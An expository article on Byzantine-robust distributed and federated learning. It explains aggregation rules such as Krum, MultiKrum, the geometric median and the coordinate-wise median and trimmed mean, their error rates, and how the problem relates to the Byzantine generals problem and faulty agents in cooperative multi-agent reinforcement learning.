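# Byzantine-robust distributed learning and Byzantine failure in multi-agent reinforcement learning

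## Learning together when some participants cannot be trusted

Byzantine-robust distributed learning trains one model across many machines when some of them may send wrong or hostile messages. Usually, a central server holds the model, and workers compute on their own data and report to it. A *Byzantine failure* is a fault in which a participant may behave arbitrarily, even with hostile intent, and the others do not know who is faulty. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, list malicious attacks, hardware malfunctions and poisoned data as sources. Researchers plan for the worst case because a method that withstands a clever attacker should also withstand a broken memory chip. The term "Byzantine failure" also appears in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn to act as a team and one of them may be faulty or hostile.

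### Distributed gradient descent

Here, a model is a list of $d$ numbers called its parameters. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that answers whether a picture contains a cat, where different parameters produce different answers. A loss function $f(w; z)$ takes the parameters $w$ and a data point $z$ and returns a number that is high when the model gets that data point badly wrong. Training searches for parameters with a low loss.

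The loss that matters is the loss on data the model has not yet met. If data points come from some unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the *population loss* is the expected loss over that distribution,

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(w; z)].$$

Nobody can compute this because the distribution is unknown. But each of the $m$ workers has a sample of $n$ data points, and worker $i$ can compute the average loss over its own sample, $F_i(w)$, called the empirical risk.

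The *gradient* of a loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters a little way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Distributed gradient descent repeats this move in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters $w^t$ to all the workers.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient of its own average loss at $w^t$ and sends that vector back. A Byzantine worker sends whatever it likes.
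3. The server combines the $m$ vectors into one vector $g^t$. In the ordinary version it takes their average.
4. The server updates the parameters, $w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\, g^t$, where the step size $\eta$ sets how far it moves, and the next round begins.

When every worker is honest and holds the same number of data points, the average of the workers' gradients equals the gradient over all $nm$ data points. The workers together take the same step as a single machine holding all the data, without moving the data. In practice, a worker usually saves time by computing the gradient on a small random batch of its data, which gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. Blanchard and colleagues use this variant, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

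The function in step 3 is the *aggregation rule*, and most of the field consists of proposals to replace the average with a more robust rule. Robust aggregation is difficult because the server receives vectors but no data, so it cannot check a worker's gradient by recomputing it.

Untrustworthy participants are a more immediate worry in *federated learning* than inside one company's data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) defines federated learning as a setting where many clients solve a learning problem together under a central server or service provider, while each client's raw data stay on the client's own device. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to around 2016 and describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, including next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard. Federated learning is meant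 to protect privacy, but it also puts the computation on millions of devices that the server's owner does not control, and Daly and colleagues concede that even checking the clients' work can be difficult.

Some recent training runs admit anyone. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics processors, trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with open participation that trained a model of 72 billion parameters. Its system includes a validator that tests a sample of the submitted updates on small batches of data to see whether the loss falls. The system also rescales each update relative to the median length, so that no participant can dominate the average by sending an enormous vector. The loss test requires data that the validator can trust.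 Ruan and colleagues note that such data are often unavailable and, like most of the theory, assume that the server has only the workers' vectors.

### One bad report out of five

Suppose five workers report gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −100 for a single parameter, and the last worker is Byzantine. The server's target is the average of the honest reports, 1.05.

The mean of all five reports is −19.16, which has the wrong sign, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction and about eighteen times as far as the honest average would move it. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which here drops the largest and smallest reports and averages the other three, is also 1.0. Both differ from the honest average by 0.05.

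Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a server combines the workers' vectors by taking their mean, or any other sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker who knows the other reports can make the result equal any vector. The worker subtracts the others' weighted contribution from the target and divides by its own weight. In the example, the four honest reports sum to 4.2, so a worker who wants the mean to be 7 sends 5 × 7 − 4.2 = 30.8. The assumption that an attacker knows everyone else's reports is strong, but it is standard in this literature, as is the assumption that several Byzantine workers can coordinate. Changing the weights does not help unless the server can set the faulty worker's weight to zero, which requires knowing who is faulty.

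If the four honest reports stay fixed, the median and the trimmed mean both stay between 1.0 and 1.1, whatever number the fifth worker sends. The attacker can still influence the result, but only within limits set by the honest reports.

That protection depends on how many workers are Byzantine. If the worker that reported 1.2 also turns Byzantine and sends −100, the honest average becomes 1.0 and the median 0.9, which is still usable. The trimmed mean falls to −32.7 if it still drops only one value at each end, because one of the two false reports remains. With a third such worker, the median is −100 as well. No aggregation rule could then protect the server, because three Byzantine workers who agree look exactly like an honest majority. This is why theorems assume that fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, $b < m/2$.

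The example makes defense look easier than it is, because −100 is obviously wrong. A false report of 0.8 would not stand out, and an attacker can spread small distortions across the $d$ entries of a real gradient, where $d$ is often in the millions or more. The median also has a practical drawback in federated learning. Daly and colleagues describe secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that protects users' privacy by letting the server see only the sum of their updates, and the server cannot compute a median from that sum.

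### The Byzantine generals

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Their generals communicate by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport later wrote that the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians also live outside Albania, and that the paper's main purpose was to give the problem its name. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) had already shown the central result, that three processors cannot in general tolerate a fault in one of them. Engineers had previously assumed that they could.

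In the 1982 version, a commanding general sends an order to the lieutenants. A solution must guarantee that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent. Messages are "oral", meaning the sender fully controls their content and nobody can prove what somebody else said.

Three generals are too few to cope with one traitor. In one case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. In the other case, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as in the first case, so he must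 attack again. By the same reasoning Lieutenant 2 must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

The general bound follows from this case. If some method let $3b$ generals cope with $b$ traitors, three generals could each play the parts of $b$ of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement with oral messages therefore requires at least $3b + 1$ generals, so fewer than one third may be traitors. Four generals can cope with one traitor if the lieutenants tell each other what the commander said and each takes the majority of the three values it holds. Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit, because a traitor can no longer misreport what another general said. Lamport and colleagues showed that, without signatures, the limit applies even to approximate agreement, because getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is just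 as hard as getting them to agree exactly.

The one-third bound does not carry over to learning with a server. The traitor in the story does harm by telling different things to different people. A worker that reports only to the server cannot do this, because it sends one vector to one recipient. The server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume to be reliable, sends the same parameters to every worker, so the workers do not need to reach agreement among themselves. The server instead has an estimation problem. It must find a vector close to the average of the honest workers' vectors, using reports that would differ even if every worker were honest, since each worker has seen different data.

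The 1982 paper touches on this second problem. It requires that the loyal generals agree, and also that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad plan. It notes that a bad plan is hard to define precisely, does not attempt a definition, and suggests combining the generals' opinions by a robust method such as a majority vote. In learning, a bad plan can be defined as an update far from the honest average, or a final model with a high population loss. One can prove theorems about both the distance and the loss.

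Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to use the older tools to make all machines agree on every step, but both have drawbacks. The machines could agree on a batch of data and each compute the same update from it, but then every machine does all the work, so distributing it has no benefit. Or they could agree on an update that one of them proposes, but then they cannot check that the proposer computed it from real data.

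Without a central server, participants in distributed learning again face the Byzantine generals problem. In peer-to-peer learning, each participant sends its gradient to all the others, and Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that Byzantine participants can prevent the honest ones from collecting the same set of gradients. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied this setting without any bound on message delays in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. They proved that the honest participants don't need full consensus, and only need to end up close to each other and to the average of their starting vectors. Their best tolerance still required at least $3b + 1$ participants for $b$ Byzantine ones, as in the original generals problem, and they proved this optimal.

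### Agents that learn to act as a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In *cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (cooperative MARL), several agents share one reward. For example, three drones might search a field for a lost hiker. Each drone's camera covers part of the field, and the whole team earns the reward when any drone finds the hiker.

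*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model. At every step, each agent chooses an action using only its local observations. The world changes in response to the combined actions, each agent gets a new observation, and the team gets a joint reward. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from the history of its observations and actions. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

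Partial views make this very hard. Amato counts $2^{32}$ policies, more than four billion, for an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations over five steps, and the team has to find a combination of policies that works. The common remedy is to train the agents centrally, then have each act on its own observations. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information that no agent will have later, such as the true state of the world or the other agents' policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the dominant approach to cooperative MARL.

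Agents that act separately each see only part of their environment, so many systems also let them exchange messages while they act. A drone might send its team-mates a vector that summarises what its camera sees. Each agent then has one policy for choosing actions and another for choosing messages, and its actions depend partly on the messages it receives.

### Updates, messages and actions

A faulty participant can do harm in three ways. It can corrupt the *updates* it sends during training, which damages the model's parameters and affects everyone who later uses the model. After training, it can corrupt the *messages* it sends while acting. For example, a drone may fly correctly but report a clear view of ground it has not searched, causing its honest team-mates to make mistakes. Its *actions* can also be wrong, as when the drone flies off or blocks the others. No server or message filter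 can intercept these actions, so the remaining agents can only adapt.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the median and the trimmed mean to counter corrupted updates. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) addresses corrupted messages between cooperating agents.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is about corrupted actions, and it cites both of those papers for the phrase "Byzantine failure". The phrase fits all three cases because in each the honest participants do not know whom to distrust. The methods transfer much less easily. A median over five workers is informative because all five estimate the same quantity, whereas three drones looking at different parts of a field have good reason to send different messages.

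## The first robust aggregation rules, 2014 to 2017

Statisticians used *median-of-means* to limit the damage from bad data long before anyone trained a model across many machines. The method splits the data into groups, takes the mean of each group, and then takes the median of those means. For example, the nine measurements 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 300 and 3 have a mean of 36. Split in that order into three groups of three, they have group means of 3, 3 and 102, and the median of these is 3. The extreme value spoils only its own group, and a minority of spoiled groups has little effect on the median.

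Yin and colleagues cite uses of the method going back to 1983. It is usually used to handle data in which extreme values occur naturally, not to defend against attackers, and Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) build their survey, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, around it for that reason. It also suits distributed learning well because the workers already hold separate shares of the data, so each worker can be treated as a group and a Byzantine worker as a corrupted one.

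Workers report vectors, so the server needs a median for vectors. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to the given points,

$$\text{med}\{x_1, \dots, x_m\} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^m \|y - x_i\|.$$

The ordinary mean minimises the sum of the squared distances. Squaring gives distant points far more weight, so a single one can move the mean anywhere.

A short argument, which appears in a slightly more general form in the work of Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, shows how well the geometric median holds up. Suppose $s$ of the $m$ vectors, more than half, lie within a distance $r$ of some target, and the geometric median lies at distance $D$ from it. Compared with the target, the geometric median is farther from each of the $s$ close vectors by at least $D - 2r$, and nearer to each of the others by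 at most $D$. No point has a smaller total distance than the geometric median, so $s(D - 2r)$ cannot exceed $(m - s)D$. Rearranging gives

$$D \le \frac{2s}{2s - m}\, r.$$

If 90% of the vectors are close to the target, the geometric median is within $2.25r$ of it, wherever the other 10% are.

### One estimate from each machine

*Distributed Robust Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2014) describes a method that uses a single round of communication. Each machine fits the whole model to its own share of the data, with a procedure that tolerates some outliers, and sends the resulting parameters to the server, which takes their geometric median.

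If the fitting method tolerates a fraction $\lambda$ of outliers, the combined scheme tolerates at least $\lambda/2$ overall, however unevenly the outliers are spread across machines. At that level, at least half the machines must hold a fraction of $\lambda$ or less. With $m$ machines, averaging the estimates would tolerate only $\lambda/m$ in the worst case, where all the outliers land on one machine. Feng and colleagues also simulated communication errors by flipping the signs of 30% of the entries in a tenth of the estimates. The estimation error was 0.31 with the geometric median and 0.78 with averaging.

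Their accuracy guarantee is less impressive because it only bounds the final error by a constant times the error of one machine's estimate. The bound is therefore typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of data points on each machine. If all $m$ machines were honest, averaging could bring the error down to order $1/\sqrt{nm}$. With 100 machines and 10,000 data points on each, the two figures are 0.01 and 0.001. The bound thus shows no accuracy gain from the other 99 machines, although they add protection. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the standard proof technique, which can show only that the result is as accurate as one normal machine's estimate. The actual result may well be better.

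Chen and colleagues point out that one-round methods also need each machine to have many more data points than the model has parameters, or the machine's own estimate is useless. A phone in a federated learning system rarely has that much data.

Researchers in distributed computing approached the problem without statistics. In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) gave each agent a fixed, convex (bowl-shaped) cost function of one variable and sought the minimum of the honest agents' average cost. Finding it is impossible in general because a Byzantine agent can behave exactly like an honest agent with a different function. They therefore settled for the minimum of some weighted average of the honest functions. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) proved that the original goal is achievable if and only if the honest functions have enough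 redundancy, which roughly means that smaller groups of honest agents must arrive at the same minimum as the whole group.

Workers whose data come from one distribution have approximately this redundancy, because each worker's average loss resembles the same population loss. The resemblance is closer when each worker has more data. Results about fixed functions do not account for sample size, so they give no statistical error rate.

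### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues returned to gradients and studied how the server should aggregate them in each round. A single Byzantine worker can control any sum with fixed non-zero weights, so they needed a different kind of rule. Averaging a random subset of the vectors doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker in this literature may also know the server's random choices, as Chen and colleagues note.

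A natural alternative is to pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. Suppose seven workers report on a single parameter. Five are honest and report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with an average of 1.06. One Byzantine worker sends −100, which pulls the mean of all seven reports far below the honest values. The other sends −15.78, which matches that mean. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks −15.78.

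The trick works because distant vectors count towards the sum. One could instead search for the $m - b$ vectors that lie closest together, but with 100 workers and 20 of them Byzantine there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ subsets to check. Blanchard and colleagues found a cheaper way to ignore distant vectors. Their rule, *Krum*, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, and it has three steps:

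1. For each vector, find the $m - b - 2$ other vectors nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score.

In the example, $m = 7$ and $b = 2$, so each score uses three neighbours.

| Report | Three nearest reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.09 |
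| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.45 |
| −15.78 (Byzantine) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | about 835 |
| −100 (Byzantine) | −15.78, 0.8, 0.9 | about 27,400 |

Krum outputs 1.0. The Byzantine workers would do better by sending plausible values. If both send 0.7, the report of 0.8 gains two close neighbours, and Krum selects it with a score of 0.03, although it is the lowest honest report. Later attacks on Krum exploit this kind of weakness.

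Krum needs $2b + 2 < m$, which is slightly stricter than an honest majority. It may still choose a Byzantine vector, so the proof has to show that such a vector cannot be far from the honest ones. The condition ensures that at least one of the chosen vector's $m - b - 2$ neighbours is honest. Because the vector was chosen, its score is also no higher than any honest worker's. For each honest worker, $b + 1$ vectors fall outside its neighbourhood. At least one of those is honest, and no neighbour is farther away than it, so distances between honest vectors limit the honest worker's score. The distance from a chosen Byzantine vector to honest ones therefore has a bound that depends only on how much the honest vectors differ.

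How close is close enough? Let $g$ be the true gradient and let $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ measure the typical length of the noise in one honest worker's gradient. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's expected output lies within $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of $g$, where

$$\eta^2 = 2\left(m - b + \frac{b(m-b-2) + b^2(m-b-1)}{m - 2b - 2}\right).$$

If this distance is smaller than the length of $g$, the expected output makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with $g$, so on average the server moves in a direction that lowers the loss. This condition and a bound on how widely the output can vary are enough to prove convergence.

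For 100 workers of whom 10 are Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 21, so the true gradient must be about 21 times as long as the noise in a single report. Workers can reduce the noise with larger batches, but halving it takes a batch four times as large. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, with a gradient of length at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. If the Byzantine fraction stays fixed, $\eta$ grows in proportion to the number of workers, so the guarantee weakens even though the number of honest workers also grows.

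The proof also assumes that every honest worker draws a fresh, independent and unbiased gradient in every round. Real workers usually reuse a fixed set of data, so after the first round the parameters depend on those data and the next gradient is not an independent draw. Because the proof assumes an unlimited supply of fresh gradients, it also cannot show how good a model one can get from $nm$ data points, and Blanchard and colleagues give no error rate of that kind.

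### From Krum to MultiKrum

Krum discards most of the honest work because it outputs a single worker's vector, with all of that worker's noise. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum repeatedly, removing the vector it selects each time, and averaging the selected vectors. They also mentioned a version that needs less computation, which calculates the scores once and averages the $q$ vectors with the lowest scores, but they did not prove that it was robust. This version is now called *MultiKrum*. In the example, with $q = 5$, it selects the five honest reports and returns their average, 1.06.

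Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied a proof. They measure an aggregation rule $F$ by its worst case,

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\|F(x_1, \dots, x_m) - \mu_H\|^2}{v_H},$$

where $H$ is the set of $m - b$ honest workers, $\mu_H$ is the average of their vectors, and $v_H$ is the spread of those vectors, meaning their mean squared distance from $\mu_H$. The supremum runs over all possible vectors and all possible choices of $H$. The numerator is the squared error of the rule. A smaller $\kappa^\star$ means a more robust rule, and it also gives a better guarantee for the model that training produces.

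For 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, their bounds put $\kappa^\star$ between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum, and between 0.50 and 2.62 for MultiKrum with $q = 90$. The previous upper bound for Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), is 6.75. No rule can achieve a $\kappa^\star$ below 0.125. These figures are consistent with the common preference for MultiKrum in practice, but the ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust here.

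Bareilles and colleagues call theirs the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved that a slightly altered MultiKrum satisfies a different robustness criterion. The altered version ignores the $b$ farthest vectors when scoring, where the original ignores $b + 1$. This change also bears on whether $2b + 2 < m$ is necessary, which Blanchard and colleagues had left open, because the altered rule tolerates any $b < m/2$, the most that any rule can tolerate.

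### The geometric median of group means

Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the case that Krum's theory leaves out, in which the workers hold a fixed amount of data. Their method differs from ordinary distributed gradient descent only in how the server combines the gradients:

1. Before training, the server divides the $m$ workers into $k$ groups of equal size.
2. In each round, it averages the gradients within each group.
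3. It takes the geometric median of the $k$ group means and uses that as the update direction.

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and with $k = m$ it is the geometric median of all the workers' gradients. Fewer, larger groups average away more of the noise in honest gradients, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt its whole group's average. The server must therefore use somewhat more than $2b$ groups, so that most groups have no Byzantine workers even if each Byzantine worker is in a different group.

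Suppose there are 1,000 workers and 10 are Byzantine. If the server divides them into 25 groups of 40, at least 15 groups are clean. Each clean group mean draws on $40n$ data points, so its error is of order $1/\sqrt{40n}$. This is about five times the error of an average over all 1,000 workers, but still much smaller than a single worker's error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. However, the server has to choose the number of groups in advance, and it may underestimate the number of Byzantine workers. If there are 13, each in a different group, most groups are corrupted and the method no longer protects against them, even though only 1.3% of the workers are faulty.

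The same reasoning gives the general rate. With about $2b = 2\alpha m$ groups, each group contains about $1/(2\alpha)$ workers and $n/(2\alpha)$ data points, so the error of its mean is of order $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. With no Byzantine workers, one group is enough and the error is of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$. Ignoring constants and the number of parameters, the error of the learned model is therefore at most of order

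$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

Chen and colleagues proved this for *strongly convex* population losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so have a single minimum. Training is then fast, and in their linear regression example the part of the error bound due to a poor starting point halves about every ten rounds. Each worker also needs far less data than in one-round methods, because no worker has to learn the model alone.

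The hard part of the proof was dealing with the reuse of the same data in every round. Byzantine workers know all the data and can choose their false messages accordingly, so the parameters come to depend on the data in ways that nobody can specify. Bounding the gradient error at one fixed set of parameters is therefore not enough, because the attackers may steer training to a point where the error is large. Chen and colleagues instead proved that, with high probability, most of the group means are close to the true gradient at all permitted parameter values at once, so the server gets a good gradient wherever the attackers steer the parameters.

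Yin and colleagues later proved that, for strongly convex losses, no algorithm can achieve a better rate than one with $\alpha$ in place of $\sqrt{\alpha}$. When 1% of the workers are Byzantine, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is 0.1, so the Byzantine term is ten times as large as it would be at that rate. With $n = 10{,}000$ data points per worker, the term is 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Because the term shrinks with the square root of $n$, making up the difference with more data would take 100 times as many data points on every worker.

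In 2017, Chen and colleagues suspected that a better algorithm or a finer analysis might remove the extra factor in their error rate. Yin and colleagues observed that robustness alone was not enough, because a server that ignores every message and always outputs zero is perfectly robust but learns nothing. It was still unknown how small the error could be, given $m$ workers with $n$ data points each and a Byzantine fraction $\alpha$, and which algorithm would achieve it.

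## Yin et al. 2018: median and trimmed mean, and their error rates

For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues found that the smallest achievable error is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, ignoring its dependence on the number of parameters. The server can achieve this error by taking either the median or a trimmed mean of each entry of the workers' gradients. Yudong Chen worked on both this paper and the previous year's geometric-median method.

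As in Chen and colleagues' setting, the workers' data come independently from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and each honest worker computes its gradient over its own fixed set of $n$ data points in every round. A fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are Byzantine, and they again know everything and may coordinate.

The goal is to approximate $w^*$, the parameters with the lowest population loss within a permitted convex set $\mathcal{W}$ of finite diameter. The error is the distance $\|w^T - w^*\|$ after $T$ rounds. The server does not need to identify which machines are Byzantine.

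### The algorithm

The *coordinate-wise median* of the vectors $x^1, \dots, x^m$ is the vector $g$ whose $k$-th entry is the median of their $k$-th entries. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* has a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2. For each entry, the server discards the largest $\beta m$ and the smallest $\beta m$ values and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x,$$

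where $U_k$ is the set of values that remain for entry $k$.

Robust distributed gradient descent runs through the same rounds as the ordinary version, with two changes:

1. The server combines the $m$ vectors into $g(w^t)$ by the median (Option I) or the trimmed mean (Option II) instead of the average. For Option II, it chooses $\beta$ before training starts.
2. If the updated parameters $w^t - \eta\, g(w^t)$ lie outside $\mathcal{W}$, the server takes the nearest point inside as $w^{t+1}$. This is a common precaution that has nothing to do with attackers.

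The following table shows both rules at work for five workers and a model with two parameters:

| Report | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Worker 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Worker 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Worker 4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Worker 5 (Byzantine) | 1.15 | −50 |
| **Honest average** | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| **Median** | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| **Trimmed mean, β = 0.2** | 1.08 | 0.2 |

No worker sent the vector (1.1, 0.2). Krum would have output one of the five reports unchanged, whereas the median and trimmed mean handle each entry separately. For example, the trimmed mean drops worker 5's value for entry 2 but uses its value for entry 1. Both rules therefore need little computation, since the server's work grows only in proportion to $md$ (up to logarithmic factors). However, neither can detect a report whose entries are plausible individually but not in combination.

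### Error rates for strongly convex losses

Suppose the population loss curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ and at most $L$ in every direction, and the server uses the step size $1/L$. With high probability,

$$\|w^T - w^*\| \le \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L + \lambda}\right)^T \|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{2}{\lambda}\Delta.$$

The effect of a poor starting point shrinks by a constant factor in every round. What remains is proportional to $\Delta$, a bound on the error of the server's gradient. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the bounds are

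$$\Delta_{\text{median}} \sim \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{trimmed}} \sim \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The *Byzantine term* $\alpha/\sqrt n$ is the error that the attack adds. The *sampling term* $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is the error that would remain with $nm$ data points even if every worker were honest. The median also has a *skewness term*, $1/n$.

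The two results rest on different assumptions about the gradient of the loss at a single random data point. For the median, each of its entries must have bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness, which for a random number $X$ is

$$\gamma(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X - \mathbb{E}X|^3}{\text{Var}(X)^{3/2}}.$$

This quantity is large when rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. The trimmed mean needs the stronger assumption that the entries are *sub-exponential*, which means the probability of a deviation larger than $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows. The server must also choose $\beta \ge \alpha$. Strictly, the Byzantine term for the trimmed mean is $\beta/\sqrt n$, which is of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$ only if $\beta$ is at most a constant multiple of $\alpha$.

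With 40 workers, two of them (5%) Byzantine, and 1,500 data points per worker, the Byzantine term is 0.0013, the sampling term 0.0041 and the skewness term 0.0007. One of the paper's experiments with handwritten digits uses these sizes. The Byzantine term in Chen and colleagues' rate, $\sqrt{\alpha}/\sqrt n$, is 0.0058. A single worker learning alone would have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.026.

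In this example, ordinary sampling noise adds more error than the attackers do. The Byzantine term becomes larger when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/\sqrt m$. For 40 workers, this threshold is about 0.16, which means at least seven Byzantine workers. The threshold falls as the number of workers grows. The following table keeps $\alpha$ at 0.05 and varies the other two numbers.

| Workers ($m$) | Data points each ($n$) | Byzantine term | Sampling term | Skewness term (median only) |
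|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,500 | 0.0013 | 0.0041 | 0.0007 |
| 400 | 150 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0067 |
| 4,000 | 15 | 0.0129 | 0.0041 | 0.0667 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |

The first three rows divide the same 60,000 data points among more and more workers. The sampling term stays the same, so without attackers this would not increase the error. But each worker has less data, so honest reports are noisier and each Byzantine worker can hide more easily. The last row has a hundred times as much data as the first, all of it on new workers. The sampling term falls by a factor of ten, but the Byzantine term does not change. If the Byzantine fraction stays the same, only more data per worker can reduce the Byzantine term.

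### Why a median can beat the reports it is taken from

For one entry of the gradient, let $\mu$ be the true value and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its estimate from a single data point. An honest worker averages over $n$ data points, so its report has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

Older proofs bounded only how far from $\mu$ a majority of the reports could lie, so they could not guarantee better accuracy than a single machine's. For a million data points in 1,000 groups, the standard bound on the median of means gave an error of order 0.03, although the plain mean of the same data has an error of order 0.001. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, showed that the median of means is more accurate than these bounds implied.

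The old argument ignored that about half of the honest reports are too high and half too low. Averages of many data points approximately follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so the median report should be close to $\mu$ even if most of the others are not. Yin and colleagues applied this idea to gradients when some of the reports are Byzantine. Their argument is easiest to follow in terms of which percentile of the honest distribution the median can reach.

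Suppose 2 of 40 workers are Byzantine and both send enormous values. The median of all 40 values then lies between the 20th and 21st smallest of the 38 honest values, near their 53rd percentile instead of the 50th. In general, a fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine workers can shift the median's rank among the honest values by a fraction of order $\alpha$.

The share of honest reports below $\mu$ also varies by chance. Even if each honest report is equally likely to fall on either side of $\mu$, 38 of them will rarely split evenly. The share typically differs from one half by about eight percentage points, and for $m$ workers the difference is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

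Finally, the reports are not exactly normal, so on average slightly more or less than half of them may fall below $\mu$. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits this effect. By this theorem, the probability that an average of $n$ independent values falls below any given point differs from the normal probability by at most $0.4748\,\gamma/\sqrt n$.

The median may therefore be off by a fraction of order $\alpha + 1/\sqrt m + \gamma/\sqrt n$ of the honest distribution. Near the centre of a normal curve, moving by a small fraction $p$ of the distribution means moving by about $2.5p$ standard deviations, and one standard deviation here is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Multiplying the two, and dropping the constant, gives

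$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt n}\right) = \sigma\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\gamma}{n}\right),$$

which is the error rate of the median.

The skewness term reflects a real bias for some data. If individual values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, most are below the mean and a few are far above it. The average of $n$ such values has a median of about $1 - 1/(3n)$. The median of the workers' averages therefore settles near 0.967 if each worker holds ten values, and near 0.997 if each holds 100, no matter how many honest workers join. Symmetric data have no such bias, although the bound still includes the term.

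### Why trimming works

The argument for the trimmed mean is simpler. Because the server discards at least $\alpha m$ values at each end, a Byzantine value can remain after trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest values. If a remaining value were larger than every honest one, all the values discarded above it would also be Byzantine, which would require more than $\alpha m$ Byzantine workers.

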